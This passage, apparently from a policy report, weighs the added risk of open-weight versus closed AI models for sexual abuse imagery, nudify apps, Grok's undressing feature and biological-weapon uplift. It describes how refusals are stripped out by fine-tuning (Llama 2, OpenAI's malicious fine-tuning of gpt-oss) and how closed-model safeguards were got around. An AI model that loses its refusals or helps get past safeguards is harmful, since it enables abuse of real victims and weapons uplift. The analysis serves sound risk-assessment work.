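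IWF does not break its totals down by model, which is the main weakness of its figures for comparing open and closed models. It calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders. That judgement seems to rest on what its analysts see and read on the forums, and they are well placed to make it because they read the discussions in which offenders compare tools. But nobody can work out from the 8,029 items how many a closed service would have prevented. The figures do establish that the material exists in quantity, that much of it looks real, and that video abuse material went from rare to common in about a year.

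### Which open models people use

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which video models people were using for sexual content. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose open-weight video generators released since 2024 with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and found ten families of models. They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most didn't let them count search results. They settled on Civitai and a separate site that archives its models, along with six Reddit forums, three for sexual content and three for general content.

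On Reddit they searched for each model's name and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive they counted models with the site's sexual-content filter on and then off, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. They also counted videos on Civitai, using explicit search terms to find the sexual ones. The table gives each family's share of the ten families' combined results, for general content and then for sexual content.

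| Model family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 16% general, 40% sexual | 41% general, 62% sexual | 91% general, 94% sexual |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24% general, 46% sexual | 9% general, 8% sexual | No data |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 9% general, 6% sexual | 24% general, 16% sexual | 3% general, 5% sexual |
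| The other seven | 52% general, 8% sexual | 26% general, 14% sexual | 6% general, 1% sexual |

Two model families account for about 86% of the sexual results on Reddit, and Wan alone accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. But Wan also accounts for 91% of the general videos on Civitai, so its lead there mostly reflects its overall popularity. On Reddit, Wan's share of the sexual results is two and a half times its share of the general ones, which is better evidence that users favor it for sexual content in particular.

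Search results are a rough measure of use. A result may be a question or complaint about a model, and some model names, such as Cosmos and Mochi, are also ordinary words. The main analysis leaves out videos that people make by combining an image generator with other tools, which Kamachee and colleagues call a substantial fraction of AI videos online. It also compares open models with one another, so its percentages don't measure open models' share of all AI-made sexual video.

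Another problem with using all sexual content as a proxy for abuse is that much of it may depict invented adults, or real ones who consented. Kamachee and colleagues used this proxy because searching for non-consensual images would have raised legal and ethical problems, and because people mostly make and share such images out of sight. They acknowledge that some of the content they counted is in a cartoon style, though none of the models they studied seemed to skew towards that style. The proxy works if people who make abusive videos choose the same models as people who make lawful pornography, but it could mislead if abusers have different needs, such as a much closer match to a face in a photograph.

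Europol's working paper is a partial check because it concerns offenders directly. It draws on police experience, offenders' posts on dark web forums, and research by an INTERPOL group. It lists Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, all open-weight image models, as the most popular base models for making CSAM, and reports that Wan is becoming more popular for turning images into video. Europol doesn't give usage shares, but its account of Wan agrees with that of Kamachee and colleagues, which makes the substitution more believable in at least that case.

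Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released in 2022, and offenders were still using it in 2026. Years of add-ons have made it a good substitute for any new image model of similar quality. Offenders had no comparable substitute for video in early 2024. The first fully synthetic abuse videos that IWF saw were jerky and unconvincing, and the more convincing videos were existing pornographic ones with a victim's face added. Then several developers released much better open video models in 2025, and offenders immediately began using them. IWF says that these releases may have contributed to the rise from 13 videos to 3,443. The timing and the precedent of 2022 support this, although changes in where the analysts looked could account for part of the rise. Releases probably add most to this harm when they make a new kind of imagery practical.

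Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are still useful once an unsafe model is in circulation. They compare this to online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined users could still find the material. The comparison is loose, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, whereas abuse images have no legal version. Their more persuasive argument is that many of the people who make fake intimate images are minors with little technical skill, who may be stopped by an obstacle that would delay an expert for an hour.

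### Fine-tuning, safeguards or privacy

Someone who downloads an image model can remove its safeguards, fine-tune it and use it in private. If fine-tuning matters most, the sites that distribute add-ons are a good place to intervene. If privacy matters most, a closed service that keeps logs may deter offenders even with imperfect filters.

The rest depends on removing the safeguards, since an add-on is useless while a filter blocks every picture it helps to make. But unfiltered websites offer the same freedom with less effort, so avoiding filters cannot be the only reason offenders run models on their own machines.

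Fine-tuning explains more of the added risk than the ability to switch off a filter. Europol states that base models are not suitable for making CSAM and that offenders rely on fine-tuned versions. The 202 models on one forum are further evidence of this. For most of the period since 2022, a person who could switch off the filter but had no fine-tuned model would have had a much less dangerous tool. This may be changing. IWF reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from a single reference picture, with no extra training. As that ability spreads, the risk will depend less on fine-tuning and more on whether a filter checks the request. Closed services can offer the same ability to their customers, which makes their filters more important than they were in 2022.

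Privacy seems to matter most to committed offenders. IWF's analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn one another against cloud services, because the provider might watch them, keep their data and trace them. Some forums ban users who try to make abuse material that way. Europol found a similar rule on a board devoted to AI-made CSAM, which had more than 165,000 registered accounts (though possibly fewer people). In exchange for privacy, members accept open models, which IWF describes as several months behind the best commercial ones and harder to set up. When Grok proved easy to misuse, forum members still mostly avoided it for fear of arrest. Grok's filters were weak but its operator could still identify users, so this is the best available evidence for separating the effect of privacy from the effect of weak filters.

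However, this evidence comes from an unusually cautious group. People who join hidden forums already expect the police to be looking for them, and a member who used a cloud service would be unlikely to admit it on a forum that bans it. NCMEC's 30,000 reports show that many other people do try using services from companies that can see what they are doing. A teenager making a fake nude of a classmate probably thinks little about logs and cares more about whether the tool works and is easy to use.

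The answer seems to depend on the offender. For the organised production of CSAM, fine-tuning supplied much of the capability, and offenders stay with open models for privacy even when a closed one is better. For fake intimate images made on impulse, the lack of a working filter and the add-ons and apps that other people have built matter more. Closing a model would do more against organised production than its filters alone suggest, because some people would not dare to use it at all. How many of them would then stop offending is unknown, and they could go back to photographs and videos of real abuse, which still make up most of what IWF finds.

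## Sexual imagery where hosted services do not filter

If closing an image model prevents so much harm because hosted services filter, a closed service without a filter should be almost as dangerous as an open model. In the invented figures for sexual imagery, removing the filter cut the gap between open and closed models from 0.715 to 0.05. Two real cases come close to testing this. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, edited photographs to undress people on request for about two weeks, although its image model was closed. Nudify apps sell the same service.

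### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Musk also owns the social network X, where users can address Grok in a post and get a public answer. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for altering real photographs. Users needed only a photograph and a short instruction to have Grok remove a person's clothes, put the person in a bikini or pose them sexually, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

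xAI could have refused any of these requests. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images in eleven days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

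The sample is so large that sampling error hardly affects the figure of 3 million. It matters more for the images of children, because the 101 found in the sample are consistent with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000. A bigger problem is that CCDH could not judge consent from the pictures, so the 3 million is not a count of non-consensual images. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images of children as CSAM, but a sexualised picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition.

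Two other counts are consistent with this. The New York Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, using one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day (article in the hearing records of the US House of Representatives, 2026). CCDH's figure for women works out at about 180,000 a day. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud looked at 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53%.

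Publishing the weights of Grok's image model would have added very little for the people making these images, who already had an unfiltered tool in an app they used every day. Running a model at home takes a suitable graphics card and some patience. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for fake sexual images of real people, and where open models made much of the material. It found 24,105 items in 41 days, or about 590 a day, compared with Grok's 270,000 a day. This comparison cannot show which kind of model does more harm overall, because the board is only one of many places where people share such images and its material was probably more explicit than much of Grok's. But it suggests that an unfiltered service with a huge audience can lead many people to make images they would never have set up a model to make.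 The formula for the gap does not include this effect.

Open weights would still have helped one group during those weeks: the dark web offenders who avoided Grok because its operator could identify them.

### Whether a closed service can be corrected

In the eleven days of Grok's output that CCDH studied, openness was almost irrelevant, and what mattered was the company's willingness to filter. The usual argument that openness still matters is that a company can change a closed service afterwards, or a regulator can order it to, while nobody can change a model that people have already downloaded.

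X limited the Grok feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Such changes can widen the gap between open and closed access. In the invented figures, if Grok's filter went from stopping nobody to stopping 80% of attempts, the chance of success with closed access would fall from 0.90 to 0.34. With open weights it would stay at 0.95, so the gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.61. A developer who judged the added risk of publishing the weights by the fortnight when Grok's filtering was weakest would badly underestimate it.

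Nobody outside the company knows how much the real filter improved, and there are several reports of failures:

- After X announced the limit to paying users, others could still edit images and undress people, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).
- After 14 January the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes.
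- Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user stated that they had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) was still citing this finding in October.

These reports show that the filter missed some requests, but not what share it stopped, because a determined reporter could find failures even in a filter that stopped nearly everything.

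Regulators moved much more slowly than the company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October it had only narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached even a provisional finding. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* also reports that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law it enforces does not cover images made in a private exchange with a chatbot.

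The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. Vergnolle notes that none of the three annual reports X had published on its service's risks mentioned Grok. The case was still undecided in early December. People have also sued xAI, alleging that it trained Grok on CSAM and left out industry-standard guardrails, but these claims remain unproven.

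The reply is right that a closed service can change, and a change after sixteen days is better than none. It is less convincing about regulation, because X acted under public pressure and the threat of penalties, and eleven months later neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ruled on whether X had broken the law. A company with less reputation to protect might have held out longer.

### Nudify services and the models behind them

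The operators of nudify apps have little reputation to protect. Their apps produce a nude image within minutes, and many of the sites also turn a photograph into an explicit video. Such apps are older than the current image generators. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that one app, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 users in the 2010s.

Nudify sites often run on open models, but their customers have the kind of access they would have to a closed one. Customers never handle the weights, and the operator could filter their requests or keep logs. Kamachee and colleagues trace the supply chain from developers who publish a model's weights, to people who alter the model for sexual content and share the result, to operators who build an app around it. The customers do not get the privacy of running a model at home, since they have to send the operator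 a photograph of the victim.

When a site depends on an open model, the harm it does should be counted as harm from open models, even though its customers use a hosted service. If the developer had kept the model closed, the operator would have had to send every photograph through the developer's API, where the developer could refuse the requests and close the account. The developer can do neither when the operator runs the weights on its own server.

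It is uncertain how many sites depend on open models. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that at least two of the ten most-visited sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The labels could be wrong, and the other sites may use open models without disclosing it. Some operators could also be getting requests past the filters of closed models. Ding and colleagues cite a Wired report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed, to edit photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis.

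The evidence that the business is large is better. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the European Union. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) had earlier reviewed 85 sites and estimated that the business might be worth up to $36 million a year. The research company Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. Visits and unique visitors are different measures, and the three sources cover different sites, so these figures do not show how fast the business has grown.

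The sites barely filter. To avoid harming a real person, the reporters for the 2026 article uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it for free, and six showed a nude result without payment. A site might still have refused a photograph of a real person. But the main safeguard seemed to be a tick box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which they could get past by lying.

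On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Providers can no longer sell AI systems in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against making such images (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), so the ban could apply to a general chatbot as well as to a nudify site. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten sites were still online the day the ban took effect, and that the exception was a site under Estonian law. This is at least consistent with the law working best on operators within its reach.

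It is too early to judge the law after one day, but there are reasons to expect difficulty. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it. The looser associations include pages that put a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudify app. They argue that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They also want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

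The operators do depend on large companies for almost everything except the model. Of the 85 sites in the 2025 review, 62 seemed to use Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. If those companies refused to serve them, many sites would become harder to find and use. Authorities can also seize a site's web address. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the New York district attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of twelve sites with sexual deepfakes of 1,200 people. But an operator who loses a site still has the model and can offer it at a new address.

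### Casual and committed users

Taking down a site, or adding a filter to Grok, will stop some users much more easily than others.

A casual user acts on impulse, often against someone they know, and has little interest in learning how image models work. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post on X that invites readers to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes. Someone who responds to such a post will use whatever tool is easiest to reach, so their success depends on whether a readily available hosted service will do what they ask. Whether its model is open or closed makes no difference they would notice.

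A better filter on the popular service does little to stop committed offenders, who already accept clumsier tools for privacy and would not have used that service anyway. A new open model may help them a great deal.

On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, most users post a photograph and ask for a fake, and a small core of producers fulfils the requests. The busiest producer made 780 items, about 3% of the total. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for just over 42% of the images, and Wan for about two thirds of the videos. These shares are approximate because they come from a commercial detector's estimates of which model made each item.

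About 56% of the items showed non-celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues see this as a shift towards ordinary victims. Part of the difference must come from where researchers looked, since one of the main sites in the earlier work allowed only celebrities. But requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, which suggests that many users had someone from their own lives in mind.

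Casual users who cannot find an unfiltered service can still ask a stranger who has an open model. This is slower than using a service, and the stranger may ignore them, so a filter on a popular service should still prevent many images. Casual users may depend more on other people for video. Cui and colleagues say Wan 2.1 needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, three times what a common image model needs and more than many home computers have. A video model can do widespread harm even if few people download it, as long as those few take requests or run a website.

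## Biological weapons

AI Snake Oil and others have argued that open models add little to the danger of biological weapons, because the information is already public and people lack the materials, equipment and skill to act on it. If so, publishing a model's weights makes hardly any difference to that danger, even if users can easily remove the model's refusals.

This conclusion is sound for a model that only repeats published facts. But language models can also help people work out why an experiment failed, and specialist models can design new proteins or stretches of DNA. The argument is weaker for both uses.

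### Public information and what beginners can find

The information is largely public. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) argue for holding developers liable when people misuse published weights, yet they accept that online resources and scientific papers contain enough to map out several feasible routes to a dangerous virus. They also cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble a virus of the kind they studied. A model that only reproduces the literature would offer these researchers little.

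A beginner may still be unable to find, understand and combine the right papers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much models help with this. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, 47 of whom had a background in science or engineering. The participants worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading closed models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet.

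Beginners with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also did better than experts who had only the internet. So at least on written tests, models add a good deal to what beginners can do with a web search. However, the participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their effort, and nobody had to carry out an experiment.

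Nearly 90% of the study's participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses from closed models, despite the models' safeguards. To that extent, the gap between open and closed models is small only because closed services stop so few people. However, the participants were asking test questions that resemble ordinary science, so the safeguards might have worked better against someone openly planning an attack.

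Earlier open models already explain textbook biology without refusing, so a new open model that only explains published biology adds little risk, and that will probably remain true.

### Three early studies

The first experiments on language models and biological weapons date from 2023 and 2024, and they seemed to contradict one another.

Gopal and colleagues held an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 17 participants, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. Each spent one to three hours with the standard version of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model, and a version that users had fine-tuned to stop it refusing. The organisers told participants to pose as terrorists seeking a particular virus and to make their intentions obvious. The standard version almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained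 all the information needed, though one person came very close.

Gopal and colleagues estimated that removing the model's refusals through fine-tuning cost only $200, compared with several million dollars to train a model of that size from scratch. They spent about $20 more fine-tuning the altered model on virology papers, which did not noticeably improve it. The experiment had no comparison group that used only the internet, so they could not tell how much of the same information participants could have found through an ordinary search. They also asked participants to say what they intended, which made refusals look more effective than they would be against someone who hid their intentions.

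Two other studies did compare using a language model with using the internet alone. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the research organisation RAND had teams plan an attack over seven weeks, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, and RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. It found at most a mild improvement in accuracy over the internet alone, which was not statistically significant.

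These results are compatible. Gopal and colleagues measured what happens when a model stops refusing, which concerns q, while RAND and OpenAI measured how much a model helps beyond what the internet provides, which concerns u − s. The results suggest that in 2023 users could easily remove an open model's refusals but gained little by doing so. Models sometimes refused RAND's participants, so its study could have missed some help that an unfiltered model would have given. All three studies tested planning and information gathering, and none included laboratory work.

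### Whether models can teach laboratory work

By early 2025 the models were much better at practical questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, which involve working out why an experiment went wrong and what to change. Much of this knowledge is tacit, usually learned through practice or from a colleague. If a model can supply it, published papers and web searches become a poorer substitute for the model.

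A model's high score on written questions does not show that it can help a beginner do laboratory work. The research group Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, in the largest trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks working alone on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills involved in producing a virus. All participants had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off, so the trial came closer to measuring what people could do with unfiltered models than with ordinary closed services.

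The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| Result | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. Taken at face value, the first row means that the models gave no uplift. But so few people finished that the trial was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

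The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the work, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners a modest benefit, or possibly none, and probably not a large one.

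A later analysis suggests that the trial supports the view that hands-on skill is the bottleneck less strongly than it first appeared to. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. They looked at one task that begins with a decision made entirely on a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the group with models had made the right choice, and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had gone on to use the wrong materials. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and the 12 successes were 41% of that group.

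Many participants therefore failed before their manual skill mattered, often because a model had given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who started the task had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted the right answer may also have been more capable at the bench. Still, it suggests that some failures that seemed to come from a lack of skill were due to a weakness in the models, which has since shrunk.

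Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's inexperience. The trial partly supports this. Experts had expected the cell-growing task to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. But the core tasks as a whole were harder than expected, and over 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete them.

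The trial did not test whether participants could obtain equipment and materials, because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and everything they needed. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, so better laboratory advice removes only one of several obstacles. Companies that check orders for synthetic DNA provide some protection, but the physician Céline Gounder points to gaps in those checks in the United States (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*).

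### Stronger filters on closed models

As models improved at this work, closed developers added protections for biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that this decision was based partly on Anthropic's own trials, which found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Each trial had only perhaps eight to ten participants. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, a label for models that could give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

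Both companies acted partly because they could not show that the models were safe, so neither decision proves that the models could do this. Zhang's thesis on profiling attackers notes that by February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A company that sells access through a service can respond to such a doubt by tightening its filters, but a developer about to publish weights has to resolve the doubt beforehand or accept the risk.

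A closed provider seems able to notice some worrying biological research and stop helping with it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked scientists from using Claude for such research. The cases do not show how many others Anthropic missed, or whether any of the five scientists meant harm. These users were also scientists, while most of the trials have studied beginners.

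Troubleshooting also gives a provider many chances to notice misuse, because someone whose experiments keep failing has to keep asking for help. The gap for troubleshooting has probably grown since 2024, because both q and uplift have risen. To use invented figures, if better filters raised q from 0.1 to 0.9 and better models raised uplift from 0.001 to 0.01, the gap would grow ninetyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.009. It would still be under 1%, but even a small gap matters a great deal when a single success could kill so many people.

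### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, a procedure it called malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes this test, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

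OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version to perform as well as possible in biology, with practice in using a web browser, and another to do the same in cybersecurity.

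The table compares the biology version with the open models of the time and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI tested in a version that does not refuse.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
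| Troubleshooting procedures not found online | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on questions that required long answers because it refused all of them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts, which testing only the released version would not have revealed. The model scored below the experts at finding errors in procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

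OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. Specialised training seems to have added less, as Gopal and colleagues had also found when they spent $20 training a model on virology papers. So f may be small for biology, whereas fine-tuning supplied much of the capability for sexual imagery. An open model seems to be more dangerous in biology mainly because users can remove its refusals. But OpenAI tried only a few methods with limited data, so a better-prepared attacker might gain more from training.

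Malicious fine-tuning achieved even less in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model on 264 problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which players find hidden text by breaking into deliberately flawed software. Its score on professional-level problems rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes more steps, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

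OpenAI estimated that the model would need about 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone with the weights could make that many tries on their own copy of the software, but repeated failures on someone else's live system would be more likely to attract attention. These cyber results come from a 2025 model, a year older than GLM-5.3.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. The first version of the paper reports that this conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, addresses harm rather than capabilities and concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

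The conclusion is reasonable for the question OpenAI asked, but comparing a new model with those already available favours release, since each release raises the baseline for the next. The comparison with o3 also favours release. It shows that gpt-oss was no more capable than a model people could already use, but they could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, with its filters and logs. Measuring the risk added by open weights would mean comparing the open gpt-oss with the same model behind such a service. The paper itself advises developers to consider absolute risk as well.

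### The open models of 2026

The next generation of open models has moved the baseline. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published an open-weight model called Beam and compared it with twelve other open models on SecureBio's tests. The table gives some of the results from its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The experts mostly answered questions matched to their own fields, so their scores are a rough guide.

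| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the experts on the test about human pathogens. Written expertise of this kind is therefore available to anyone who can download and run a large model, or find a host that will run it for them. In a separate test with 398 high-risk biology requests, most of the models refused no more than 36%. The exceptions were the open model Muse Glimmer, which refused 77%, Beam, which refused about 65%, and gpt-oss, which refused 61%. Even in these three models, refusals offer limited protection because a user can remove them.

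Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. An expert then scored the plans. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

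The company concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The many zeros support this conclusion, but the trial is weak evidence because it had no internet-only group, nobody entered a laboratory, and five hours is very short compared with the weeks a serious attacker might spend. The score of 56 deserves more attention than a usual outlier because the danger comes from the rare person who succeeds, and a trial of twenty people can hardly show whether such people are one in ten or one in a thousand.

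Beam refused about 5% of the questions on the advanced biology test, so that score came from a version with its refusals still in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to consider malicious fine-tuning. Beam's scores were measured without such fine-tuning, so they may understate what a malicious user could get from the model.

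Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as no material change relative to comparable open models. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison, but with a lower baseline. Beam may well add little risk now that Kimi K3 is available, just as gpt-oss added little when DeepSeek R1 was already available. But the companies chose these standards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so there is no agreed level of risk at which a developer should stop, even if its model adds little to the previous one.

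For troubleshooting, the gap is small for most single releases but growing for open release as a whole. Its current size is unknown. Measuring it would take a laboratory trial in which one group used a current open model without refusals and another used the same model behind a good closed service. Gopal and colleagues came closest when they compared two versions of Llama 2, but their study involved no laboratory work and used a model that is now very old.

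### Specialist design models

Biological design models learn from proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. A researcher gives the model a partial sequence or a desired property, and it returns a candidate protein or stretch of DNA. Scientists use these models to look for medicines and useful enzymes. Many of the developers are universities or non-profit institutes that routinely publish the weights. The Arc Institute did so in 2025 with Evo 2, one of the largest models of DNA at the time.

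The formula does not work well here because it compares an open model with the same model behind a filtered service, and many design models have no such service. Without one, q cannot be measured. One exception is the protein model ESM3, whose developer published a small version in 2024 and offered larger ones through its own service. Even with such a service, a filter would have little information to use. A request for a protein does not state its purpose, and the provider would have to judge whether a molecule that may never have existed is dangerous.

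The uplift from design models is also unknown, which is no reason to assume it is small. A beginner could do little with a sequence, because someone still has to make it and test whether it works. A skilled team could do more, and without a design model it would have to rely on older design software and a great deal of trial and error. Design models might therefore affect how harmful an expert attack could be more than how many people could attempt one. The trials described above cannot settle this, because they tested general language models, mostly with beginners.

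General models may also let more people use specialist software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves using software tools. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three tasks, which had previously required experience in both biology and programming. The tests took place entirely on computers, and the agents were weaker where a task needed new reasoning instead of published knowledge.

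If beginners come to depend on a general model to operate a design model, a closed general model could partly limit misuse of an open design model. The general model's provider would see the conversation in which the user explained what they wanted, even though the design model received only a sequence. An open general model would remove that check, and so could add risk through a design model that the general model's developer had never tested.

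## Cyberattacks

Someone who asks a language model to find flaws in a piece of software need not explain why, just as someone who asks a design model for a protein need not say what it is for. A company's security staff and intruders do the same work to find flaws, until the staff fix them or the intruders use them to get in.

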